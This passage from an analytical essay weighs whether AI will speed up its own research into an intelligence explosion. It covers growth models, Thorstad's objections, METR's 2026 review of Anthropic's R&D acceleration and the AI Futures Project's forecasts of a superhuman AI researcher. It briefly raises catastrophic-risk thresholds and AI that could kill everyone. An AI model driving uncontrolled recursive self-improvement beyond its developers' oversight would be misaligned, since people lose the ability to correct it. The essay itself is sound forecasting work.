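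If r is 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps doubling at a constant pace. Above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and each doubling is quicker than the last. Below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
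| 0.5 | twice as long | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

This restates the earlier cases. Software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), so it grows linearly when r is 0.5, exponentially when r is 1, and to infinity in finite time when r is above 1.

The calculation assumes that ideas are the only limit on how fast AI researchers make progress. It also assumes that r stays constant, although r must fall as software approaches its best possible performance. An explosion could therefore begin and then stop, and its size would depend on how long r stayed above 1.

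### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that growth will then stay exponential or faster while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem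 and not from whoever is working on it.

That is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but Thorstad's own example shows that r can be far above 1 even when research productivity falls steeply. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. Counting the research done before 1971 would lower the figure somewhat, but r would remain far above 1. Chips don't design their successors, however, and AI research may have much lower returns.

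The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and training runs and experiments take time even if the researchers think instantly. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, so a bottleneck of this size would rule out infinite growth but not a very fast transition.

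Thorstad also argues that ability grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, as Thompson and colleagues found in chess and Go. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invited defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a measure of ability that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year later, grows exponentially in minutes but only linearly in the logarithm of minutes, so it meets his challenge only if minutes are the better scale for ability.

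None of these objections implies that machines will stay within the human range. By 2023 the best chess program was rated more than 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's record, even though progress involved no feedback loop and hardware gave diminishing returns. If the two ratings are comparable, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.5 per cent of the points against that program. Steady growth can therefore take machines far beyond people in at least some fields, although people would have much longer to prepare than in an explosion. Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion is strong, but it is much weaker as a case against gradual superintelligence.

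The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2010 by arguing that small gains in ability have large effects. He suggested that Alan Turing was only a little better at designing machines than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important. A 10 per cent improvement in one generation of AI might then produce an improvement of more than 10 per cent in the next. Thorstad replies that Turing's case is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

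Given those replies, the example does not support the claim that growth will keep accelerating. But Chalmers was right that a small change in a number can have large consequences. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the company's first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

### Which height is dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to extrapolation for a different reason in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But they argue that people mostly want to know what a system at a given height on the graph will be able to do, and the graph doesn't show this. Nobody can work out in advance which perplexity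 corresponds to which level of chess, let alone the perplexity at which a system could kill everyone, so developers can only find out by running the AI.

This counts against confident late dates as much as confident early ones. Suppose METR's time horizon is equally likely to reach the dangerous level at each of the next ten doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, there is a 10 per cent chance of reaching it within 3.6 months and a 50 per cent chance within 18 months. Ten years at that pace would contain 33 doublings. Someone who extends the same line and says that danger is at least ten years away is claiming to know that none of those 33 doublings reaches the dangerous level, and the line isn't evidence for that.

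A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by choosing an observable event, such as AI taking over all of a company's research. But it can be hard to tell when AI has crossed even a threshold that a company defined in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, after seeing extensive internal data, and still could not be more certain that the models had crossed the threshold.

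### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The review accompanied the most direct test so far of whether the feedback has begun. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied AI research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

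METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

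*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

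Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so that other AI developers wouldn't see it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material, much of which it says had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of 1.9 therefore has public support, but readers have to take the 80 per cent judgment on trust.

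The published data could also fit a curve with a jump at Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump there, with progress otherwise unchanged, but says that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well.

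The distinction affects the forecast for next year. If a one-off jump worth 0.9 years of progress had come on top of the old pace, the past year would also have brought 1.9 years of progress, but the next year would bring only one. With dprkay's combination, the next year would bring 1.6 years of progress.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. The pace of algorithmic improvement depends in turn on labour and on compute for experiments. If this pace is proportional to the square root of their product, tripling it through labour alone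 requires nine times as much labour.

Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps tenfold for labour, and says substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. That is close to what METR's figures imply, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. They calculated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group had earlier found measurable progress to be slower than in the scenario, but that comparison covered things such as test scores and revenue, which can be behind the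 scenario even when AI's help with research is ahead of it.

Their main forecast, made using several methods, is of when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
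| Extending the speed-up that staff report, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that give a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

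The dates are fairly close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most of them rely on Anthropic's data, and the group says that METR's report influenced it more than anything else. The earliest date is also sensitive to the estimates behind it. It moves later if the model's runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's help must then have grown more slowly than in a typical run. If the true overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of what METR considered unsurprising, and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the gain, AI's contribution would be a factor of only 1.24. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, before working out why their model failed to predict the speed-up. They warn of possible modelling errors but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

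### Sceptics' replies

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that compute for experiments was a likely driver of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but companies also use compute to test ideas before they train a large model. By Cotra's formula, a fourfold increase in experiment compute beyond its usual growth would double the pace of algorithmic progress without any help from AI. Such an increase would come from spending, so the faster progress would not show whether AI was speeding up its own development.

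If Anthropic got a late boost from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspected, that would also make the acceleration temporary. This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. However, the 80 per cent estimate concerns the acceleration in October 2026, and Anthropic removed the reasons for it, among other things.

Even if AI is the main cause, a faster pace doesn't show that r is above 1. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the feedback into three links: a more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. He finds the first link much stronger than he had thought. On the second, he says that doubling the pace without running short of compute rules out the most pessimistic views of the compute bottleneck, but that a shortage could still appear later.

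Sceptics who attribute less of the recent speed-up to AI have to attribute more of it to AI research having become easier, which would strengthen the third link. Davidson still thinks the key question is whether the whole loop can accelerate with compute held fixed. He thinks the evidence makes an explosion moderately more likely, but far from inevitable.

Tadepalli's other objection concerns what happens after AI takes over AI research. METR studied progress on well-specified tasks at one company. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often agree that AI may automate AI research, but think progress elsewhere will depend on collecting data in each field. Naam's figures give some support to that view, because they show AI doing far worse on the daily work of OpenAI's and Google's staff than METR's chart implied.

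A superhuman AI researcher might learn from much less data than today's models need, or find better ways to collect it. But while a test can show in a day that a new training method works, patients in a heart drug trial may have to take the drug for years before anyone knows whether it prevents heart attacks.
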